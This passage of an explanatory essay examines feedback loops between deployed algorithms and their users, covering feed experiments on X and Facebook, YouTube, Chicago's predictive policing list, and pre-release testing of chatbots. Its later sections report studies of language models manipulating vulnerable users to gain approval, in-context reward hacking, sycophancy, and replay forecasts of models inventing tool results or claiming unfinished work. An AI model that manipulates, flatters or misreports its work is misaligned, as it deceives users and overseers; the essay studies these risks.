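Matias and Wright name six patterns of feedback that could help an assessor decide what to measure. *Reinforcing* keeps people close to their past beliefs and behaviour. For example, teenagers of colour who search for people who look like them may get results full of stereotypes. *Herding* draws people towards whatever is already popular. It spread stolen photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence on Reddit in 2014, but also brought attention to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020.

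*Suppressing* hides things from people. Advertising systems sometimes learn to show women fewer job openings, though a platform can also suppress lies meant to stop people from voting. *Clustering* brings together strangers who behave alike, such as patients with the same illness or potential members of a hate group. *Dividing* makes groups more separate and more hostile to one another. *Optimising* steers people towards a goal that may not be their own, as when Uber's software nudged drivers to take fewer breaks.

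In this list, "reinforcing" refers only to personalised feedback that entrenches an individual's habits. In the broader engineering sense, herding is usually a reinforcing loop too. The patterns can also overlap, and most can do good or harm. An assessor who recognises herding knows to watch whether popularity leads to more popularity, but does not know how fast it will grow or whether the result will be a protest movement or a harassment campaign.

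Matias and Wright hope that such concepts will become as useful as the concept of bias. They say bias cannot be tested in adaptive algorithms because these algorithms reflect people's behaviour. This claim is too strong, since Ensign and colleagues measured how far patrols departed from estimated crime rates. But Matias and Wright are right that equal treatment would not always remove the harm. For example, Reddit would not have been better if it had promoted stolen photographs of men as widely as those of women.

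They set three conditions for a useful assessment. It must consider the human causes of a problem as well as the algorithm. It needs new knowledge, including general science about feedback as well as monitoring that detects problems as they occur. And it must include affected communities as equal partners in understanding and solving the problem.

### A new video ranking for teenagers

Suppose a video platform wants to change how it ranks videos for its two million users aged 13 to 17. The new rule gives more weight to whether a viewer finished similar videos. It predicts watch time in past viewing data better than the current rule does. An assessor could begin by tracing the feedback loops that might form after release.

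| Loop | Chain of responses | People affected | Unknown before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer's feed | A girl finishes a dieting video → the rule shows her more → she finishes more | Teenagers who are anxious about their weight | How many more videos each one leads to |
| Creators | Viewers finish extreme videos → the rule promotes them → creators make more | All viewers, and creators of milder videos | How quickly creators adapt |
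| Friends | A boy copies a dangerous stunt → his friends search for it → the rule promotes it | Classmates, including some who don't use the platform | How many will copy it |
| Evasion | The platform blocks a search term → users invent a new spelling → the rule learns to promote it | The teenagers the block should protect | Which terms will come next |
| Boredom | The feed becomes repetitive → viewers skip videos → the rule shows fewer of that kind | All viewers | Whether boredom arrives before harm |

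The first four loops are reinforcing and the last is damping. Their net effect on a girl's feed depends on how many more dieting videos she finishes, on average, as a result of finishing one. If that number is 0.6, one chance viewing leads to 2.5 viewings in total, by the same arithmetic as for the rumour. If it is 1 or more, the total keeps growing. The company could estimate the number in a small trial by randomly withholding an occasional dieting video, which is safer than adding one.

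For the trial, the platform could give the new rule to 20,000 randomly chosen teenagers and compare them after four weeks with 20,000 who kept the old one. It could count the teenagers in each group whose feeds are more than a quarter dieting or self-harm videos. Suppose 1% have such feeds under the old rule. Even an increase to 1.3% would mean 6,000 more teenagers with such feeds after full release.

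The platform also has to decide in advance how large an increase would stop the release. If the limit is 0.3 percentage points, a harmless rule has about a one in 800 chance of exceeding it by accident, but a rule that adds 0.3 points would pass about half the time. With a limit of 0.15 points, the platform would catch that rule about 92% of the time and stop a harmless one about 7% of the time. The lower limit is easier to defend because a needless delay costs the company some revenue, while a missed increase affects thousands of teenagers.

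One credible report linking a serious injury to a promoted video should pause the release while staff investigate, even if the trial has not yet shown a statistically clear difference. The platform could let a child-safety manager whose pay does not depend on watch time pause the release and restore the old rule without asking anyone. The platform should not train other models on the trial's data until the manager has approved it.

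This plan would miss some effects. If creators make more extreme videos, both groups will see them, so comparing the groups will not reveal the effect. The platform could look for it by releasing the rule in some countries before others. Classmates who don't use the platform appear in none of its data, so someone would have to ask schools about dangerous stunts.

In Data & Society's terms, the share of dieting videos is also an impact and not a harm. To learn whether the videos affect eating or mood, researchers would need to survey some of the teenagers, with their consent and their parents'. Teenagers could also help design the measurements. They might know, for example, that the worst dieting advice now appears in videos labelled as fitness. If many girls are looking for such videos because of bullying at school, changing the ranking may only send them to another site.

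### Assessing what nobody can predict

One objection is that assessors cannot assess the impact of an adaptive algorithm if they cannot predict what it will do. An official document could even make matters worse by presenting a guess as knowledge. Matias and Wright accept much of this objection. They warn that impact assessments "can do more harm than good" without new knowledge about feedback. Their example is the Instagram restrictions, which were well meant but made without this knowledge, and which backfired.

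Canada's scoring rules can understate risks when officials lack information. The government instructs officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because a safeguard nobody can confirm earns no points. But a department that doesn't know whether a decision's effects are reversible gets the same score as one that has established that they are.

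Officials could instead report a range. Suppose a system has 80 risk points from known answers, and the unknown answers could add as many as 20 more. Its score is then between 47% and 59%, so it could belong at Level II or Level III. Treating it as Level III until someone finds the answers would give the department a reason to look for them.

The objection is weaker against assessments that set limits on what a company may do than against those that end in a forecast or a single score, because a sensible limit does not always require a forecast. The assessor of the video ranking cannot predict how many teenagers will develop an eating disorder, but can still decide where to put the most monitoring, because an eating disorder is worse and harder to reverse than a boring feed.

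Assessors who rank risks by severity still need some idea of how likely each one is, because they could imagine a chain of events connecting almost any software to a death. Evidence from similar systems helps them separate plausible chains from remote ones, but it helps less with a system unlike any before it.

A safety margin protects against errors in an estimate. Suppose researchers estimate how many more dieting videos each finished video leads a viewer to watch, and the true number could be up to 1.5 times their estimate. If the platform adjusts the rule until the estimate is below 0.6, the true number will be below 0.9 and viewings will not multiply indefinitely. A daily cap on dieting videos requires the platform to know even less, because it limits exposure however strongly viewers respond. But the cap works only if the platform can recognise the videos, and the evasion loop makes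 that harder over time.

Regulators or managers can also attach conditions to a release, such as a limit on the number of users, and let permission expire unless the company produces new evidence. The limit should account for rare harms that the trial could have missed. If the new rule seriously injures none of the 20,000 teenagers in the trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000, at 95% confidence. Among two million teenagers, that rate would mean about 300 serious injuries. Extending the rule to 100,000 teenagers next would put far fewer at risk than a full release and provide better evidence than the first trial.

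Deployment can still be refused when a harm would be severe and irreversible and nobody could detect it in time to stop it. Matias and Wright consider a ban appropriate when an algorithm's harms strongly outweigh its benefits and nobody has found a way to manage them. They cite a California city that banned predictive policing in 2020. But they warn that bans can also cause harm. Content moderation algorithms are known to discriminate, yet banning them could expose millions of people to threats and hatred.

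A fair assessment therefore has to include what would happen without the new system. Canadian officials must state this, and the video platform should too. If it rejects the new ranking, two million teenagers will keep the old one, which may have harmful feedback loops that nobody has looked for.

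## How far people and deployed algorithms change each other

The video platform needed to know how many more dieting videos a teenager finishes as a result of finishing one. A similar number determines how much any test without users misses. If users' responses to each change in an algorithm's outputs cause a further change a tenth as large, the test would underestimate the eventual effect by about 10%, by the same arithmetic as for the rumour. If the further change is half as large, as in the watch-time example, the test would miss half of the eventual effect. If users' responses counteract the change, the test would overstate the effect.

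Few studies have measured this number. Most measure only one half of the loop, either how outputs affect people or how people's behaviour affects outputs. Many measure political opinions, although a loop can run through clicks and follows without changing anyone's opinion.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 came closest to observing a whole loop. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

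| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

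Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, the researchers call such effects small by convention but note that they emerged in only seven weeks. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off changed views by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a full reversal.

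The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who moved to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, 599 participants ran a browser extension that recorded what they would see on each feed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, people moved to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed. The algorithm had changed whom people followed, so it affected what X would show them even with the algorithm off.

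The size of that last effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points. Its persistence is also partly inferred. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts, but no participant made both switches, and there was no follow-up. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure.

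The table offers weak evidence that the loop levels off. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched to the algorithm did not view Zelensky positively, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along. If the two groups were otherwise similar, most of the effect would have appeared within weeks.

### Meta's election experiments

Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election mostly found no effect on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

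A second experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more content from the other side, but there was no measurable change in any of eight preregistered measures of attitudes, which included hostility towards opponents and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect.

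Both experiments measured how a change in outputs affects people, which is half of the loop. Both also took something away from people who already used the platform. The X experiment suggests that this kind of removal is a poor way to measure the algorithm's initial effect on users, because they keep following the same accounts. Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook also cut them off from the accounts they followed. As Gauthier and colleagues note, leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation. Leaving in 2020 reduced reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed its preregistered threshold for significance. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the 2020 deactivation experiment as part of the same project as the two feed experiments.

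The feed experiment also had a control group whose feed changed midway. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during an overlapping period.

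If the emergency changes caused that whole fall, then for every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78 without the changes (59/0.76), instead of the 59 it had with them. Facebook's ordinary algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by 22%, not 41%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods did not match exactly. It also bears more directly on what people saw than on whether their attitudes changed.

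People involved disagree about how openly Meta handled the changes. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Engineers made the changes, rather than the algorithm adapting on its own, but an outsider who sees only a feed's outputs would struggle to tell which had happened.

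### Effects that a comparison of individuals can miss

Immediate reactions to a feed are easier to detect than lasting ones. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, people who read tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm felt better about their own political side and worse about the other than people who read a chronological selection. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts reduced anger by 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, and seeing more had the opposite effect. These emotional changes were not detectable after the experiment.

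A bigger gap is that people who write posts, like the creators in the video-ranking example, keep writing for the algorithm during an experiment because most of their readers stay on it. People whom the experiment moves to a chronological feed therefore still see posts written for the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives this as a reason why the Meta experiments could miss part of the effect.

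*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate network-wide effects with a model. In the model, a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated, even though the X experiment found no change in individuals' polarisation. But people using that feed can see only leading accounts that they have already retweeted, so the model leaves out new follows, the route that mattered most on X.

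Twitter's own data cover the other half of the feedback loop, which is what the algorithm does with people's behaviour. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that the company had kept on a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study did not measure how people then responded.

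### What viewers would have watched anyway

A recommender that shows people extreme videos is following their tastes, not forming them, if they would have chosen the same videos without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate users' own preferences from the recommender's influence. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one.

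On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history began copying someone with moderate tastes. A few far-right videos remained on the homepage after the bots had watched 90 videos, but they almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40, so the sidebar behaved like a damping loop.

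This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing reluctant viewers towards the far right in 2023, but weaker evidence about how viewers had acquired their tastes. The real people had chosen their videos on YouTube, where they were already seeing its recommendations. If years of recommendations had led someone to like a channel, the bot copying that person would have kept watching it, and the method would have counted the habit as a preference. Bots do not acquire tastes, so the experiment measured only how the recommender responds to behaviour. It also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and it cannot show what YouTube's algorithm did before the company changed it in 2019.

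Other findings support the view that users' preferences matter more than algorithms. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed viewers for many months and found no average increase in radical viewing. What people watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found conspiratorial content on other sites. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) gave people either an algorithmic or a chronological timeline on X for a week, and found that their attitudes changed less than their behaviour.

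### A police list that supplied suspects

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, described earlier, shows how an algorithm's outputs can change behaviour in a way its designers did not intend. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot version, which named 426 people in March 2013. The police were supposed to use the list to prevent shootings. The study compared the people on the list with a weighted group of similar people who were not on it, and followed both groups for a year.

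People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and the researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. After the list appeared, homicides in the city fell by about four a month, but the decline was probably part of an existing trend, because the researchers found similar falls when they tested other months as the start date.

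The way people were chosen for the list could also explain the result on arrests. Police staff used their own intelligence to decide which high-scoring people went on it, so they may have picked people they already suspected, and the comparison could not fully correct for that. Commanders gave the list little attention. It did not come up in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings.

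The extra arrests would create a feedback loop only if they raised people's scores. In the pilot, they mostly could not. The first model counted how often police had arrested someone together with a future homicide victim, or with an associate of one, so an arrest alone did not raise the score. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version counted arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, whether or not they led to a conviction. An innocent person arrested because of the list could therefore have received a higher score.

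Even then, the loop ran only when someone recalculated the scores, and nobody did between August 2016 and January 2019. The feedback that Matias and Wright describe was possible in the later system, but its strength is unknown. Neither the Chicago police nor the RAND Corporation, which had evaluated the pilot, evaluated versions two to five.

*Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, suggests that the arrests may have rested on weaker evidence. It compared people who barely qualified for the pilot list with similar people who barely missed it. Those who qualified were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, mainly because of people with earlier drug arrests.

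### New spellings for banned words

People adapt most visibly when an algorithm keeps them from something they want. *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Chancellor and colleagues, examines 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram banned searches for several of their hashtags, users invented increasingly complex variants, such as the one in the paper's title. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with these variants discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts by the wider community of people with eating disorders.

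Testing the ban against posts made before it took effect would have shown that it blocked every chosen hashtag. The test would not have predicted the new spellings users invented, which made the blocked list less complete every week. Instagram's staff could add new terms to the list, but users could invent them faster.

There is strong evidence that people evaded the ban, but weaker evidence for Matias and Wright's conclusion that the ban made things worse overall, because there was no comparable version of Instagram without the ban to measure against. The most committed users were probably the most willing to learn new spellings. If so, posts with those spellings would have been more disturbing than average even if the ban had not changed anyone's state of mind.

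A comparison of platforms also suggests that a ban may do better than no ban, even if many people evade it. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) studied discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. Users of all three sought support in similar ways, but weaker moderation, as on X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify praise of anorexia. The platforms attract different people, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

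Users kept adapting after the study. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* describes how they later stopped attaching hashtags or other telltale words to such posts. A word filter cannot detect these posts, and a moderator has to judge an ambiguous picture of a thin body without any text to help.

### Biases that pass from people to AI and back

Laboratory experiments can control both how people influence an algorithm and how it influences them. In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

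Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. For each group of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they worked with the network, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials with it, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad" 61% of the time. No such bias developed when the advice came from other people.

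The experiment covered one pass through the loop, from people to an algorithm to other people. Nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, either, and such feedback is a common source of damping. Even without it, the first group's share of "sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in later ones.

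The same kind of influence can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm changed their judgement about as much in the wrong direction, but they believed it had influenced them less. Users' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether a system has affected them.

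Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. People who saw such images became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of a set of faces was probably the financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. These choices would affect a later image generator only if they entered its training data, for example through the pictures people publish.

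### Chatbots that agree with their users

For chatbots, different studies have measured the two halves of the loop. Jain and colleagues, as described earlier, found that a profile of the user made several models more agreeable. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, found that flattering replies were common across leading models. They also found that such replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and led them to trust, prefer and depend on the chatbot more.

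Together, the two results suggest a reinforcing loop. A chatbot's agreement could lead people to use it more, which would give it more of their history and make it more agreeable. But the studies involved different people and models, and neither followed anyone through the whole loop.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a loop could affect beliefs. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a colleague is trying to get her fired, and assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Each time it agrees, she triples the odds that she is right, so after it agrees in three separate conversations she is 98% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed with her either way, its replies gave her no evidence. A sceptical friend could break this loop, as could learning that the chatbot also agrees with the colleague.

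### When approval is the reward

A model that learns from users' approval can earn more of it by giving better replies or by changing users so that they approve more easily. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) drew attention to the second way and showed that whether a model learns to do this can depend on seemingly unrelated details of training.

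Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot. Version A gives candid advice and gets 70% approval every week. Version B gradually makes its users want reassurance, and its approval rises from 66% in the first week to 70%, 74% and 78% in the next three. The company will choose A if it compares only the first week, but B if it compares the whole month, because B averages 72%. A longer A/B test can detect a feed that slowly drives users away, as in the earlier example, but it can also favor a chatbot because it has slowly changed its users.

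Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in small simulated environments. Programs that learned only from immediate rewards generally did not learn to influence later conditions. When an outer process repeatedly copied the programs that had performed best over a longer period, some did learn to. The researchers proposed moving programs between environments so that none receives the rewards of changes it caused. In the chatbot example, the company could show both versions to new users in the fourth week, and version B would fall back to 66%.

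Williams, Carroll and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. At that rate, a test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

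Part of the missing evidence has since come from live products. OpenAI thought that training on thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and Cheng and colleagues found that real people trust and prefer flattering replies. Both support the view that training on approval can favour flattery, but they don't show that a deployed model has learned to change its users because changed users approve more. Testing that stronger claim would take months of data on the same people.

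A model with fixed parameters can enter a similar loop, as Pan, Jones and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a model wrote social media posts, received its earlier posts along with measures of their popularity, and tried to write more popular ones. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic, although only the model's prompts had changed.

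The audience in that experiment was simulated, so the change might be faster or slower on a real platform. A change too small to notice in one round can build up over many, as with the trading algorithm's order size, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing over more rounds of feedback. The stored profiles that Jain and colleagues studied make the problem more pressing because a profile can continue the loop after a conversation ends.

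### Where the effects were large

X's algorithm had the strongest effects on people who were new to it, and on Republicans and independents, who were already more open to the conservative posts it promoted. Democrats' views hardly changed. A company that tests an update on its established users may therefore see little response, then a stronger one when it launches in a new country or attracts a different kind of user.

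Effects also lasted longer when they left a record. A followed account keeps supplying posts, an arrest can count towards a risk score for years, and a chatbot's profile of a user carries over into the next conversation. People's anger at hostile posts left no such record and had faded by the end of the experiment. On YouTube, the sidebar soon stopped reflecting old viewing habits, but the homepage reflected them for longer.

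Bias grew most when the right answer was hard to learn from the data. Glickman and Sharot retrained their neural network on correct labels, with 3% switched to "sad", and its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. They then used random labels, 53% of which were "sad". With nothing else to learn, the network answered "sad" every time because that guess was right most often, and its bias was 50 points. By the same reasoning, a model that learns from people's opinions of job applicants is at greater risk than one that learns whether a machine part broke.

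Users' motivation also mattered. People who wanted banned material kept looking for ways around Instagram's filter, whereas most people given a different news feed had no particular reason to resist it. Isolated tests are therefore likely to be least reliable for safeguards that some users want to defeat.

People's behaviour changed more readily than their partisan identity. Neither the seven-week experiment on X nor the three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram detectably changed how hostile people were towards the other party, but both changed how much people used the platforms, and the X experiment also changed whom they followed. Feeds respond to usage and follows, so an algorithm can considerably alter its own future outputs without changing how its users vote.

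## Whether simulated users and replayed conversations predict behaviour after release

The experiment on X needed nearly 5,000 paid participants and seven weeks, and it could only test an algorithm the company had already released. Before a release, developers rely on cheaper substitutes for users. They have a language model play the user, give a new model conversations that people had with an older one, or score a recommender on old clicks. In studies that compared them with real people, these substitutes have been poor at predicting how well people do with a chatbot's help, and better at predicting how often a model misbehaves in its first weeks of use.

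### Patients who leave things out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a medical scenario, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had language models play the patients.

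| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using models did, and chose the right response about as often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, compared with 95% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. Users often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what they wrote. In about half of the conversations where a model did mention a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and a third of these were correct. Of the conditions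 people listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than at random.

The simulated patients' average score for naming conditions was closer to the human result than the models' own score was, though still far too high. They were worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. If their predictions had been perfect, people would have scored about ten points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. For choosing a response, people scored only two to three points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. Exam questions on the same conditions did not predict people's results any better. Models scored above 80% on some sets of questions even though fewer than 20% of the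 people using them succeeded on the matching scenario.

These failures happened within a single conversation, before anyone could learn from experience with the chatbot. They show that testing without people misses what people contribute, but they are not evidence of a feedback loop that builds over time. The participants were also not ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions and recover some of the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will help real users.

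Researchers have since tested newer products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines how ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises on how urgently people need care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the number of failures testers find depends partly on how they pose the questions. The second study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people now do better with a model's help.

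Test format affects results outside medicine too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Some of the difference between tests and real use therefore comes from format rather than from how users respond, and developers can reduce it by testing a model in the format people will use.

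### Customers who are too helpful

In the study of simulated customers described earlier, Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The score averaged six measures, covering how the model wrote, shared information, asked questions and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the service. The best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against one another.

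The agent completed 63.6% of tasks for people and up to 77.8% for simulated customers. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect 222 failures in 1,000 such tasks and get 364. Simulated customers tended to provide every name, date and order number at once, whereas people waited for the agent to ask. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

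A simulator that doesn't write like a person can still predict an agent's success rate fairly well. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers in each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher for overall likeness to people, but its gap was 17.2 points. A developer who wants to forecast success rates should check the simulator's rates against those from real people rather than rely on how human it sounds.

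Improving a simulator is difficult. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates widened from 18 to 29 points.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulated customer could raise the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the agent never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it completed all five times.

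The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks therefore averaged 50%, close to the 45.2% the agent achieved with Americans. But the simulations underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. Chance may explain part of this pattern. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

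The simulation also did not show differences between groups of people, because a single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

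Testing with simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations might keep correcting the agent's actions when real customers needed clearer questions.

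In both studies, the human customers followed a script. Someone with a real order and a refund at stake might behave differently from both the scripted customers and the simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations

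OpenAI avoids having to imitate users by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company turns these replays into forecasts. The team replays a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model, and a second model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The team uses the share of replies that show each behaviour as its forecast, then runs the same check on the model's real replies after release.

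The 1.3 million conversations came from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous rate, under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
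| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of some harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that provoked bad replies in the past, got it right in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because none of the models produced extremist content during the test. Without those three cases, replays were right in 9 of 10 and the usual test in 7. Across all 20 behaviours, replays predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

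Across 20 behaviours and three releases, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common behaviours. Some behaviours were hundreds of times as common as others, so a method could get a high correlation just by telling common behaviours from rare ones. A developer could do that by looking up each behaviour's previous rate.

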